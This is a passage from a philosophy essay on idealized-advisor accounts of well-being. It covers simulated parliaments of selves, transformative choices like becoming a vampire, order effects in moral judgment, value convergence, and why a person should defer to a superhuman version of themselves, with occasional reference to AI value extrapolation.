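Muehlhauser and Williamson propose a parliament of simulated selves, adapting Nick Bostrom's suggestion for acting under moral uncertainty. The AI would simulate many versions of the person, starting from different times in his life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions would join the parliament, where they would vote and make trades. A member who cares a great deal about quiet evenings and very little about travel could give way on travel in return for getting its way on evenings.

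The parliament avoids the amnesia model, since each member lives only one life and doesn't need to forget it. It also gives a way to combine conflicting advice. But no member can properly compare their own life with the others, as Muehlhauser and Williamson admit. A member who has lived only as a monk, for example, doesn't know what it is like to love living in a city. The members may therefore all misjudge how good their lives are.

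The outcome also depends on the voting rule. Suppose a parliament of 100 must choose between a monastery, a village and a city.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | Monastery | Village | City |
| 35 | City | Village | Monastery |
| 25 | Village | City | Monastery |

If each member votes for their first choice, the monastery wins with 40 votes, even though it would lose a straight contest against either the village or the city by 60 to 40. The village would also beat the city by 65 to 35. Most people would probably choose the village, but H never agreed to a voting rule, so the AI has to pick one for him. Trading might change the result again.

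Someone also has to decide who gets a seat. If the AI moved ten seats from the monastery's supporters to the city's, the city would have the most first-choice votes. Muehlhauser and Williamson note that if most of H's possible paths led to madness, a randomly selected parliament would be mostly mad. They add that sufficiently detailed simulations of H might be people to whom we had obligations.

The parliament is better than picking one voice, and if nearly all the members agree, the seats and rules matter very little. But it only combines limited views under a rule for settling their disagreements, which doesn't give H a bird's-eye view. H+ can't choose that rule if we are using the parliament to work out what H+ would say.

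### An adviser who pities H

Sobel's bleakest objection is that an adviser who has known far better lives might decide that H would be better off dead. People sometimes feel that they would be better off dead when they imagine surviving with severe brain damage. They compare that life with their present one and may not notice that it could still contain much worth having. H+ might judge any human life in the same way.

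Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that the parliament deals less clearly with this objection. Its members might all have advanced far beyond H and pity him.

A bias like this may work like loss aversion. People typically count a loss about twice as heavily as a gain of the same size. Suppose a life is worth living if it scores above zero, and that H's life scores 10 and H+'s scores 1,000. If H+ compares H's life with its own, it sees a loss of 990, which might feel like a loss of 1,980. If it compares H's life with zero, it sees a gain of 10. So a designer could require H+ to judge H's life by what it contains for H, not by how far it falls short of H+'s own.

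That would correct the bias if it is only a bias. But H+ might also disagree with H about how good a life must be to be worth living. It may think that lives with human levels of boredom and backache are not worth living, even without comparing them to other lives. In Shemmer's terms, we could ask whether H+ can justify this judgment to anyone H has reason to trust. Very few people who enjoy their lives would accept it, however patiently someone explained it.

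If H+ finds human life so limited, recommending that H be enhanced would seem more natural than recommending that he be killed. Enhancement is kinder, but H may not want that either. An adviser that thinks H should become like itself may have appreciated H's life fully and found it poor, or may just have lost touch with the things that make that life good. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations an ideal advisor lacks "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, H values summers with his daughter partly because he knows he will have only so many before she leaves home, and H+ can understand this perfectly well without feeling it.

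Sobel himself wrote in 2009 that accounts based on informed desires were still the most plausible ones available, though he didn't claim to have answered all the legitimate worries about them. He thinks the purpose of informing someone is to give them an accurate forecast of what an option would be like, so that if they want it, they want it as it really is. An idealisation that can't provide this forecast loses that justification. On this view, H+ can help H more in choosing between two holidays than in choosing between two characters he could have.

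### Becoming a vampire

The philosopher L. A. Paul gives an example of such a choice in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). You have one chance to become a vampire. It won't hurt, you will gain remarkable powers, and you can never go back. Your friends have already done it and love it, but they tell you that you can't understand what being a vampire is like until you become one.

Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can transform someone. It is epistemically transformative if it teaches them what something is like and they could not have learned this any other way, as when a person first tastes a durian. It is personally transformative if it changes what they care about or who they take themselves to be. Becoming a vampire is transformative in both ways, and Paul thinks having a child often is too.

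She argues that you can't make this choice in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and asking which you prefer, because you can't imagine being a vampire well enough. She suggests you could instead choose based on whether you want to discover what your new life and preferences would be like.

H+ could help H with the epistemic part. It might have been a vampire, or be able to predict exactly how H would take to being one. John Stuart Mill thought that the best judge of two pleasures was someone who had experienced both, and H+ seems to qualify. But the vampires also qualify, since they were all once human, and they judge that being a vampire is better using preferences they got from being vampires. So even if H+ correctly tells H that he would love his new life, that doesn't settle whether he has reason to want it now.

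Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, tries to bring such choices back within ordinary decision theory. If you don't know how much you would like being a vampire, he suggests that you treat this as one more thing you are uncertain about, assign probabilities to the possible answers, and maximise expected value. Your friends' reports are evidence. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) he turns to the change in preferences itself, and proposes that a person should give some weight to what each of their past, present and future selves wants. In outline, the value of an option X is

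V(X) = w₁U₁(X) + w₂U₂(X) + …

where U₁, U₂ and so on are the values that the different selves give to X, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, which add up to 1. Pettigrew thinks the weights can reflect how much the selves have in common, but he doesn't think that rationality settles them exactly.

Suppose that H now gives 10 to staying human and 2 to becoming a vampire. If he stays human, his later self will also give that life 10. If he becomes a vampire, his later self will give that life 20. To keep things simple, consider only H now and one later self. Staying human is worth 10 whatever the weights are. Becoming a vampire is worth

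2(1 − w) + 20w = 2 + 18w

where w is the weight on the later self. This is above 10 only if w is more than 4/9, so the later self needs at least 80% as much weight as H gives himself now.

H could become a vampire through small upgrades that each remove 5% of his remaining original connections. If he weights his later self by the share that remains, the change is worthwhile after four upgrades, when the vampire gets 81% as much weight as H, but not after five, when the vampire gets 77%. H could reasonably have chosen a slightly different weighting and reached the opposite answer.

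The numbers also have to be on the same scale, and as with the smoker, we can't work out that scale from behaviour. If we doubled all of the vampire's scores, his new life would score 40, and he would need only about 21% of the total weight. Rosati notes that Allan Gibbard defends a nineteenth-century view he finds in Sidgwick, that comparing utility is as much of a problem within one person's life as between people. If this is right, being the same person as the vampire doesn't help H compare their satisfaction. The parliament can avoid the problem by counting votes, but then it ignores how strongly each member feels.

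It is also unclear which future selves deserve any weight. If H became addicted to heroin, his later self would want heroin very badly, and might still have most of H's memories and traits. A rule that weights selves by how much they share with H would then give the addict considerable weight. Most people would want to give him less, because they think the drug produced his preference in the wrong way. But the vampires' love of being vampires also came from the change itself. To treat the two preferences differently, H+ has to decide which changes of preference are improvements, and it can't work that out from the weights.

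None of this matters when H and all the selves he might become want the same thing. If they would all prefer that his daughter recover, any set of weights gives that answer, and so would nearly any parliament. H+ can tell H how to help her recover without knowing whether he would be better off in a monastery. The weights matter when H is choosing what to become. The selves disagree about that choice because it is what makes them different.

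## Would every route to superhuman ability lead to the same wants?

The vampire and the man who stayed human disagree because they have led different lives. But two versions of H could disagree even after all the same experiences, if they had them in a different order. H becomes H+ by learning facts, hearing arguments and gaining faculties, and if the order of these steps affects what H+ wants, the outcome is path-dependent. Railton hopes to reach A+ through a series of small changes, but this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect what A+ wants.

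Beliefs about the world needn't be path-dependent. For each new piece of evidence, an ideally rational reasoner multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by a number that reflects the strength of that evidence, and the order of multiplication doesn't change the result. Suppose H thinks a mushroom is as likely to be poisonous as not. One test result quadruples the odds that it's poisonous, and another, independent result halves them. He ends up at two to one that it's poisonous, whichever result he sees first.

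The order of a person's experiences may affect what they end up wanting. Suppose H gives half his concern to strangers and half to his family. An argument for impartiality would move the strangers' share halfway to 100%, and a week of nursing his sick daughter would move it halfway to zero. If he hears the argument first, the share rises to 75% and then falls to 37.5%, so the resulting H+ puts family first. If he nurses his daughter first, the share falls to 25% and then rises to 62.5%, so the resulting H+ puts strangers first.

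Perhaps H+ would notice that it was giving too much weight to whatever happened last, and correct for this. With the mushroom, it can work out the corrected odds using the rule for combining evidence. But there is no agreed rule for combining an argument with a week at a bedside, so H+ could spot the bias and still not know how much it should care about strangers.

New faculties might matter more, because they change how H judges everything that comes later, including which upgrades to accept. If he first gains an exceptional ability to feel what other people feel, he may refuse an upgrade that lets him switch feelings off. If he gains the switch first, he may see no point in the empathy.

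The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example of a step we might want to leave out. A novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, but it regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. He would call that brainwashing now, but after reading the novel he would say that it had opened his eyes. Anyone working out what he would want if he were superhuman has to decide whether that version of him has read it.

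### When does H+ definitely want something?

Some wants may be the same whichever reasonable route we choose. We can say that H+ determinately wants X if every acceptable extrapolation procedure returns X, and that it is indeterminate whether H+ wants X if only some do. This resembles Lewis's hope that we can rely on counterfactuals that are true on every reasonable way of weighing similarities.

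Suppose three acceptable procedures each teach H all the relevant facts, let him settle his moral principles and give him greater empathy, but start in different places.

| What should the AI do? | Facts first | Principles first | Empathy first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cure H's daughter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enhance H's own mind | No | No | Yes |
| Give most of H's wealth to strangers | No | Yes | Yes |

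H+ determinately wants the AI to cure H's daughter. It is indeterminate whether H+ wants the AI to enhance H, because only the H+ that began with an enhancement came to like the idea. It is also indeterminate what H+ wants done with the money.

Suppose the designer decides it is wrong to alter H's feelings before H has had a chance to think, and so drops the empathy-first route. H+ then determinately wants the AI to leave H's mind alone. If the designer drops the facts-first route instead, H+ determinately wants strangers to get most of the money. Dropping the principles-first route leaves both questions open. H is the same in all three cases.

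Excluding a route can settle a question about what H+ wants and never reopens a settled one, so a designer who wants clear answers has an incentive to be strict about which routes are acceptable. If only one route is left, H+ determinately wants whatever that route leads to wanting. If none are left, H+ determinately wants everything and its opposite, because any claim about all acceptable routes is trivially true when there are none.

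The designer could go with the majority of routes, but the result would depend on how he counted them. If he split the facts-first route into ten, according to which science H studies first, and all ten gave the same answer, a two-to-one vote on H's money in favour of strangers would become a ten-to-two vote against them. Yudkowsky calls such differences among extrapolations "spread", and his proposal has a way of dealing with it.

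### Who decides which routes are acceptable?

Carlsmith uses this problem to criticise idealizing subjectivism, the view that what a person should value is determined by what an idealised version of them would value. He had roughly held this view himself.

A subjectivist can't test a procedure for idealising H by checking its output against what H should value, because on this view the output is what makes it true that H should value something. Something other than accuracy has to make one procedure better than another.

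Giving H full information, which some suggest is the best procedure, may not tell him how to weigh his daughter against strangers if everything he knows so far doesn't. He could try to bring his general principles and his judgments about particular cases into balance, a method philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Then he would have to decide how many of those judgments to give up for simpler principles. Scientists can defend their preference for simple theories if simple theories tend to be true. Carlsmith doesn't see why that preference should carry over to values if there is no independent truth about them.

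H could choose the procedure himself, but he may be as torn about how to reflect as he is about everything else. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to vote on them using the best rule. H's choice might also vary with the weather or what he had for breakfast, and an AI can't infer a settled choice from his behaviour any more than it could infer the smoker's values. Even a firm choice would have a strange authority, since it could overturn any of H's other values but not be overturned by them. If H's favourite method implied that he should stop caring specially about his daughter, he might reasonably conclude that the method was flawed.

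Letting H+ choose the procedure is circular, because we need a procedure to produce an H+ we can ask. That H+'s approval of the procedure that produced it would count for little, just as the potted plant's waving leaves couldn't justify reading Fred's volition from them.

More checking doesn't solve the problem. Suppose ten copies of H think for a thousand years, and take each step only after another ten copies have considered it for a thousand years and approved. Someone could always propose a hundred copies, or a million years, or more copies to check the checkers. Carlsmith says it feels like a game of naming the largest number. Anyone who ran such a process would stop when the money ran out, and might be happy with the result. But a subjectivist needs the process to define what H should value, and it is hard to see why that should depend on whether there were ten copies or a hundred.

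This is a strong argument against the existence of a neutral procedure, but it doesn't show how often reasonable procedures would disagree. Carlsmith himself thinks that few of his possible idealised selves would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as they could, so he can still say that doing these things would be a mistake for him. How much else is settled depends on how much considered values vary with the route taken to reach them, and there is some evidence about that.

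### Moral philosophers and the order of questions

Nobody can put H through ten thousand years of reflection twice, but psychologists can test whether people answer the same moral questions differently when the order changes. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, did this with professional philosophers, other academics and people outside academia. In two of their stories, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In Switch, a bystander diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In Push, he stops it by pushing a heavy person into its path. Philosophers rated the two acts as equally good or bad 54% of the time when they read Switch first and 73% when they read Push first. The figures for other academics were 55% and 71%.

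People who have just condemned Push tend to judge Switch more harshly to match, but accepting Switch first rarely makes people more lenient about Push.

In a second study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions that would make the effect smaller. They asked 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects to rate each act from 1 (extremely good) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (extremely bad). Switch averaged 3.2 (slightly good) when it came first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. The difference was 0.18 for Push and 0.31 for Drop, in which someone pulls a lever to drop the victim into the trolley's path. These figures combine both groups, and the effect was not significantly smaller among the philosophers.

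Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the rest, but this didn't measurably reduce the order effect. The 40% of philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about these problems weren't measurably less affected either. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two acts equally when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second.

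The wording of the options also affected the philosophers' choices. Participants read about a disaster and chose between saving some of the people for certain and gambling on saving all or none of them. 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the options gave the number of people who would die, compared with 32% when equivalent options gave the number who would be saved.

*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a 2021 guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that researchers have since confirmed the order effects.

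These results make it harder to assume that order effects disappear as people get better at moral reasoning. But the philosophers had human memories and took a minute or two, and each saw the cases in only one order. H+ could simulate itself reading them in both orders and notice that its verdicts differed. It would still need a reason to choose between condemning both acts, accepting both, and finding a principle that distinguishes them. The share of participants who rated Push and Switch equally rose from 24% to 45%, so the order may have made no difference to most of them.

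A shift of this size would do little harm if H+ corrected it later. It would matter much more if H+ turned an early verdict into a principle and applied it everywhere. The 2012 study found signs of this. It asked philosophers about the doctrine of double effect, on which killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect. After seeing the cases in one order, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% after seeing them in the other. In the second study, the figures were 59% and 62%, which is no real difference. So there is good evidence that order affects individual verdicts, but only weak evidence that the effect grows as people reason further.

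### Would rational agents agree?

Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that we can have some confidence that the desires of fully rational agents would converge. If they converged on everything, every route to full rationality would lead to the same wants, whether or not it started with H.

*Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* quotes Smith's evidence for this: "moral argument tends to elicit the agreement of our fellows". Disagreements that once looked hopeless have gone away, so today's may too.

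But people can come to agree for reasons that have little to do with argument. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay about whether future people will converge on the right values, gives the example of the Mormon Church. In 1890, the church's president, under intense pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Liberal values may also have spread because they suit industrial economies, or because the countries that held them won wars. None of these causes would affect a solitary H+.

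Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, argues that Smith doesn't adequately justify his confidence in convergence, or his claim that nobody has any reasons, in the relevant sense, unless rational desires converge. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, rejects his earlier book's account of how we can criticise someone for wanting a thing for its own sake, and looks for a better one in the nature of agency. Convergence seems to need such an account. If H+ wants monasteries for their own sake on one route and cities on another, and neither want is open to criticism, more reasoning gives neither version of H+ a reason to change what it wants.

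Moral realists, who believe moral facts exist independent of what anyone thinks, can argue more directly that H+ could discover these facts by any route, just as it could find out how many grains of sand are on a beach. Forethought agrees that realism makes shared moral beliefs more likely but doubts that everyone would act on them. If moral beliefs automatically motivate people, H might avoid learning a truth that would make him give away his savings. If they don't, H+ might know what is right and not care about doing it.

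In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) tries to argue from intelligence to ethics without relying on moral facts. He considers an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its programmers can't settle in advance every question about what counts as a paperclip, such as whether a clip still counts if it is 20 nanometres long or if there is no paper left for it to hold. The AI therefore has to work out its goal by making its beliefs and aims fit together.

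Petersen thinks the aims also have to fit together over time. He borrows the philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save on the anaesthetic, but she knows she will be horrified that day and cancel, so she would have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. A coherent agent avoids this by treating its later selves as partners in one project.

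Petersen argues that an AI that can copy itself and swap memories has no sharp boundary between its later selves and other agents that carry on its project. The AI also has no sharp boundary between itself and its designers, so it should see their goals as continuous with its own, and then the goals of the people whose projects the designers carried on. That leaves it looking for a goal that fits with everyone's, which he thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is. He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical.

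Even if each step is plausible, H+ could find several sets of goals that are equally coherent. Petersen mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. All three versions of H+ in the table could also be perfectly coherent, though they don't all agree about H's money.

### What would pull the routes together?

Much disagreement comes from factual mistakes, or from errors in reasoning that people admit once someone points them out. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to be good at correcting both. It could also let each person simulate billions of long reflections from different starting points. If two routes lead H to different wants only because H picked up a false belief on one of them, this help should make those wants converge.

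If there are no moral facts, Forethought doubts that the rest of the disagreement would go away. Suppose two people both come to believe that only pleasure and pain matter. They still have to agree on what pleasure is and which experiences contain the most of it, including experiences nobody has had yet. Forethought calls these choices "free parameters" and sees no reason why different people would set them the same way. H's routes at least start with the same intuitions, but H formed those intuitions without having had any of the new experiences.

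The essay compares reflection to walking. Two people who leave the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whichever way they went, but they may not be after a hundred miles. A simple model shows what this comparison assumes. Suppose each step of reflection moves one of H's values up or down at random by about one unit. After n steps on each route, the typical gap between two routes is

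√(2n)

which is 14 after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000. Now suppose that something also pulls the value back, so that each step first removes a tenth of its distance from some fixed point. The typical gap then levels off at about 3.2, however long H reflects.

So even after long reflection, the routes could lead to the same wants if something pulls them all towards the same point. Evidence does this for beliefs about the world. Moral facts might do it for wants, if such facts exist and H+ cares about them. H's own nature might also do some of this, since he is likely to go on loving his daughter whatever order he reads the arguments in.

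In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith questions whether a shared human nature would make people's values converge. He starts from Yudkowsky's worry that an AI with slightly wrong values could end up with almost any values after reflecting on them. An agent with a false belief makes wrong predictions and gets corrected, but nothing in the world corrects an agent for having the wrong goal. Carlsmith asks why this wouldn't also be true of people, whose minds are messy too. People have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, but he thinks nobody has shown that these similarities are enough.

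He compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. In ordinary life they agree about most things, such as whether to cure a painful disease. But if each had complete control of the future, the classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarian would prefer it empty. A very powerful agent has far more options to choose from, and the best option for one goal may be worthless for the other.

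Carlsmith thinks that many humans would make a much better future than a paperclip maximiser would, and he doesn't conclude that people's values are hopelessly far apart. He also points out that someone who took the argument to its limit would have to distrust their own future self, whose values might change slightly after reading a book or falling in love. He takes this as a reason to look harder at the argument's assumptions, especially that a single agent will push its values to the extreme.

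That assumption also affects how much the differences between H's routes matter. The H+ that gives strangers 37.5% of its concern and the one that gives them 62.5% would both tell an AI with a hospital's resources to treat H's daughter first and then the other patients. If the AI had a galaxy to work with, its options would go far beyond any choice H had ever made between his family and strangers, and the two versions of H+ might want very different things.

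## Why should a person be guided by what a superhuman self would want?

Even if every acceptable route leads to the same H+, and we know what this H+ wants, H can still ask why he should be guided by those wants.

Carlsmith raises the question with a story about "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favourite world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines, which compute something the human Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. When Joe asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no. Joe can create this world or one where happy puppies play in the grass. He can see what is good about the puppies, but galaxy Joe warns him that choosing them would be a terrible mistake.

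If there is a fact about whether galaxy Joe is right, even a small chance that he is might be enough reason for Joe to create his world. Suppose that world is worth a thousand times as much as the puppies if galaxy Joe is right, and nothing if he is wrong. Then Joe should create it instead of the puppies if he thinks the probability is above 1 in 1,000. But it isn't clear what this is a probability of. Joe already knows that he would agree with galaxy Joe if he became him, and he wants to know whether that gives him a reason to agree now.

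H+ might have two kinds of authority. A doctor has authority about whether H needs an operation because she is likely to be right, but H has authority over whether she operates because it is his body. If H+ has only the doctor's kind, H could still refuse its advice, even if the advice were excellent. An AI that acts on what H+ wants without asking H assumes that H+ has both kinds.

### Four possible grounds

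If H+ is H, following H+ looks like a way for H to govern himself. But a friend of Carlsmith's was distressed by the thought that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Even if every theory of personal identity agreed that this villain would be him, it is hard to see why he should start being cruel now. H+ also does not have to be H to give good advice. Sobel points out that visitors ask locals which restaurants are good, and that it would be strange not to ask for fear that the answer would give them alien desires.

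Identity seems more relevant to the right to decide, but H already has that right, and H+ is imaginary. Even if H would have lent his neighbour his car, she can't take it without asking. Murphy mentions a similar objection to John Rawls, who argued for principles of justice by asking what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. Critics such as Ronald Dworkin questioned whether the decisions of these imaginary people bind real ones.

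What someone would agree to matters when nobody can ask them. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because the patient would want it. Joe is a little like that patient, since he can't understand what galaxy Joe is offering. But Joe is awake, so someone could at least ask him whether he wants to rely on galaxy Joe's judgement.

Perhaps H+ has authority because it shares H's values. If a wise stranger cared about H's daughter, and about everything else, exactly as much as he does, H would have good reason to listen to the stranger, and it would hardly matter that she had never been him. But she would have nothing to tell him if she were as ignorant as he is. She must also care about the same things he does. If she loves her own daughter exactly as H loves his, she shares his values in one sense, but she might still take the last dose of a medicine for her own child when his needs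 it too.

H+ could drift away from H in a similar way. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a "ghost" version of himself that can leave his body and visit any place or time. He expects the ghost to lose some interest in him once it sees how small a part of the world he is. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI, replied that he saw no reason to imagine his own ideal self that way. H could say the same about an H+ that had lost some interest in his daughter.

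Relying on shared values can also make H+ unnecessary. Carlsmith describes a robot whose goal of making paperclips is stored in a particular slot in its program. Engineers could make the robot far more intelligent and check that the slot hadn't changed. But they wouldn't need the improved robot to tell them what the original valued, because they could read the slot. Humans probably have no such slot, and an idealizing subjectivist can't justify trusting H+ by saying it shares the values it is supposed to settle.

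Knowledge makes the wise stranger more useful than an ignorant one, but knowledge alone gives her no authority over what H should want. A fraudster who has studied H for years may know him better than he knows himself, and an AI that only wants paperclips could know everything H+ knows. Knowledge and shared values together are a much better basis for guiding H, and they explain why the helper who knows where the diamond is should give Fred box B.

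Finally, H might endorse the procedure that produces H+ and so give H+ authority, much as a patient's consent authorises an operation. But Carlsmith notes that some people would endorse a procedure that locked in their false beliefs before they could learn better, or would happily look at images that hack the brain. Their consent would give H+ little authority. Conversely, the furious squash player should leave the court even if he would reject any advice from a calmer version of himself.

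H could add a safeguard to the procedure he endorses by distrusting any influence that would have persuaded him whatever its message was. Carlsmith discusses this idea and credits it to a conversation with the researcher Carl Shulman. A pattern of pixels that could convince H of anything would fail this test. But H's love for his daughter might fail it too, because he would have loved a different child just as much. A harmful message could also pass the test if it works only because of what it says.

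### Why improve H before consulting him?

Moral realists can simply answer that if there are facts about what is good, a calm and well-informed person is more likely to get them right. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks what a subjectivist can say instead.

Sobel quotes an example about a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to charge the battery and clean the mechanism, because this makes the watch more reliable. But if the watch's reading determined the time, repairing it would be pointless, because whatever it showed would be correct. Subjectivists think a person's wants determine what is good for them, so they seem to have no more reason to improve the person before consulting those wants than to repair such a watch.

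One answer is that following people's actual wants gives absurd results. Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post, similarly objects that if something is wrong for you whenever you disapprove of it, then everyone is infallible, so nobody can make moral progress and there is no point in reflecting.

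Enoch accepts for the sake of argument that idealised wants give the right results, but he replies that someone could construct many theories with the same results, so a theory needs something else in its favour. A subjectivist who keeps improving H until the answers look right seems to rely on some other idea of what is good for him.

Enoch also considers David Lewis's appeal to everyday practice. When we don't know whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust our reaction more once we have. Enoch thinks we do this because we believe, perhaps falsely, that there are independent facts about value to detect. A subjectivist could respond that our ordinary thinking about value is confused and offer idealised wants as a replacement that keeps the useful parts. Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't refute this version of subjectivism. This is a large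 concession because, as Sobel observes, many prominent subjectivists, including Railton, presented their theories in this spirit.

Sobel's own reply relies on his idea that information lets a person want an option as it really is. He compares idealisation to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order. Nobody has to know which flavour ought to win, and the tester could even run the test blind. The precautions help to get an independent fact right, but that fact is what each ice cream tastes like, not what is valuable. Sobel adds that someone who wanted to rig a theory to produce particular answers would be unlikely to choose full information, because it is hard to know what fully informed people would want.

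Enoch answers Sobel's reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel's defence seems convincing for ice cream, but it doesn't extend easily to H+. Suppose the tester gave the woman a new tongue that could detect a thousand more flavours, then asked which ice cream she liked. We would learn what someone with that tongue likes, which may not be what she would enjoy with her own. So Sobel's argument supports giving H facts about his options, but not new faculties, unless he will have them when he lives with the result. It gives only limited support to ten thousand years of reflection, since H might spend very little of that time finding out what his options are like.

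One could also say that the woman wanted a flavour she would enjoy all along, and the test just told her how to get it. Sobel discusses a similar view from the philosopher Donald Hubin, who gives authority to the things a person already wants for their own sake. Hubin treats disappointment with something as a sign that the person never wanted it for its own sake. On this view, H+ has no authority of its own and only works out how to get what H already wants. This fits the man with the petrol well. But Carlsmith suspects that such examples make idealisation look easier than it is, because the only mistake in them is about means. H+ would also have to resolve conflicts between things H wants for their own sake.

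Loeb (1995) attributes the lasting appeal of full-information theories to two powerful intuitions about value, one motivational and the other epistemological. Roughly, the first is that what is good for H should be able to motivate him, and the second is that H can be wrong about his good and learn more about it. Loeb argues that understanding these intuitions shows both why the theories have survived so many counterexamples and why we should reject them.

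The two intuitions are easy to satisfy together when H+ is only slightly better informed than H. Lonnie is wrong to want milk, but once he hears that he is dehydrated, he will want clear liquids. Satisfying both is harder the more H+ differs from H. Galaxy Joe has corrected every factual mistake Joe ever made, but nothing he says about his machines makes Joe want them.

### Can H leave the decision to H+?

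Carlsmith argues that deferring to an ideal self can be circular even for the ideal self. He considers a simple theory on which something is good if, given full information, you would believe it was good. Suppose an ideal self, H+, has full information and wonders whether pleasure is good. On this theory, the answer depends on what H+ would believe given full information. H+ already has full information, so the answer depends on what it does believe, which is what it was trying to decide. Whatever H+ comes to believe will be true, but the theory doesn't help it form the belief.

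Carlsmith accepts that theories based on desire can avoid this circle, because H+ might have a desire without having to decide on one. Railton asks what A+ would want, so the objection doesn't directly apply to his theory.

But Carlsmith thinks the circle comes from a wider problem, which he calls passivity, a term he takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. A passive person treats every choice as an attempt to match some standard outside themselves. If H's standard is what H+ wants, and H+ is just as passive, then H+ will look for another self to obey, and so on without end. Carlsmith concludes that some of H's choices have to create a standard. This would be true even if every way of idealising a person led to the same result. His friend could learn that he would become a Voldemort under ideal conditions, treat this as one more fact about himself, and decide not to follow that self. Carlsmith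 says this makes his view more like existentialism than like a poor substitute for moral realism.

He still values ideal selves as advisers. He trusts his ghost partly because it isn't much cleverer than he is and can't directly modify its mind. He also imagines letting the ghost copy itself, build galaxy brains and found a civilisation. At first he would be strongly inclined to defer to the ghosts, but his confidence would fade as their values became harder to understand. In the end, deciding whether to follow them would be more like creating something than discovering it.

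This brings back some of the infallibility that idealisation was supposed to remove. If H's choice creates the standard, there is no standard by which that choice could be wrong. Carlsmith accepts this and admits he hasn't worked out how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one. He suggests that a person who picks between two identical things doesn't care which they get, while H would care a great deal. That difference is real but may not be enough, because someone who chose a career by tossing a coin could come to care about it deeply, and the choice would still have been arbitrary.

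In the discussion below the essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the judgement of an idealised self doesn't work as a definition of what is good, but called it a useful heuristic. People busy fending off catastrophes can often describe a safer version of themselves whom they would trust more, including with decisions about how to improve further. Christiano expects the heuristic to lose its value quickly once they have fixed the most urgent problems. He also thinks that even the simplest improvements involve value judgements, because they can strengthen some of a person's conflicting desires at the expense of others.

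Christiano's heuristic gives H+ the kind of authority a doctor has. H only has to think that H+ is in a better position to judge than he is, which doesn't require any idea of a perfect adviser.

Wei Dai asked whether idealizing subjectivism might be a placeholder until we understand what morality really is. People in the past might have done reasonably well with a similar theory about mathematics, that you should believe whatever an idealized version of you would believe. That theory seems unattractive now because we have more direct accounts of mathematics.

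Carlsmith replied that he used to think of the view similarly. He reasoned that if there are moral facts that idealised people always discover, H+ will be right. If there are moral facts that idealised people might miss, consulting H+ is still the best H can do. And if there are no moral facts, what H+ wants settles the matter. He is now less comfortable with this reasoning, partly because it assumes there is a definite procedure for producing H+.

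Wei Dai's suggestion also partly answers Enoch, because H can be unsure whether subjectivism is true. If he thinks there is some chance that moral facts exist, he has the realist's reason to listen to H+, and the reason is stronger the higher he thinks that chance is. Carlsmith thinks such facts are unlikely, partly because realists can't explain how our beliefs would come to match them. Wei Dai considers this weak evidence, because humans may not be smart enough to have found the explanation.

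### Choosing an ideal self

A 2022 paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese* drops the assumption that there is only one H+ and lets the actual person choose among them. Its example is a woman called Greenie who wants health, happiness and good relationships, and very strongly wants to protect the environment. Fully informed and coherent versions of her might include a marine biologist, an investor in green technology and a violent eco-terrorist.

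The paper considers favouring the version most like the actual Greenie, but argues that every version is equally an improved Greenie. It also considers letting the versions vote, but Greenie could hardly work out the result. She might also feel no motivation to follow it, because her ideal selves could support the same action for incompatible reasons.

The paper's own answer is that Greenie should do what one of her ideal selves would want her to do, the one she would choose to be if she were aware of them all. That self then acts as a trustee, with discretion to run her life in her interests even against her present wishes. Greenie is free to choose any of her ideal selves, including the eco-terrorist. She can also change her mind later, but her ideal selves will then be different because they will take her earlier commitment into account.

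The paper argues that Greenie can make the final choice, even though her ignorance and confusion were the reason for idealising her, because her ideal selves have already removed the options that depend on ignorance or bad reasoning.

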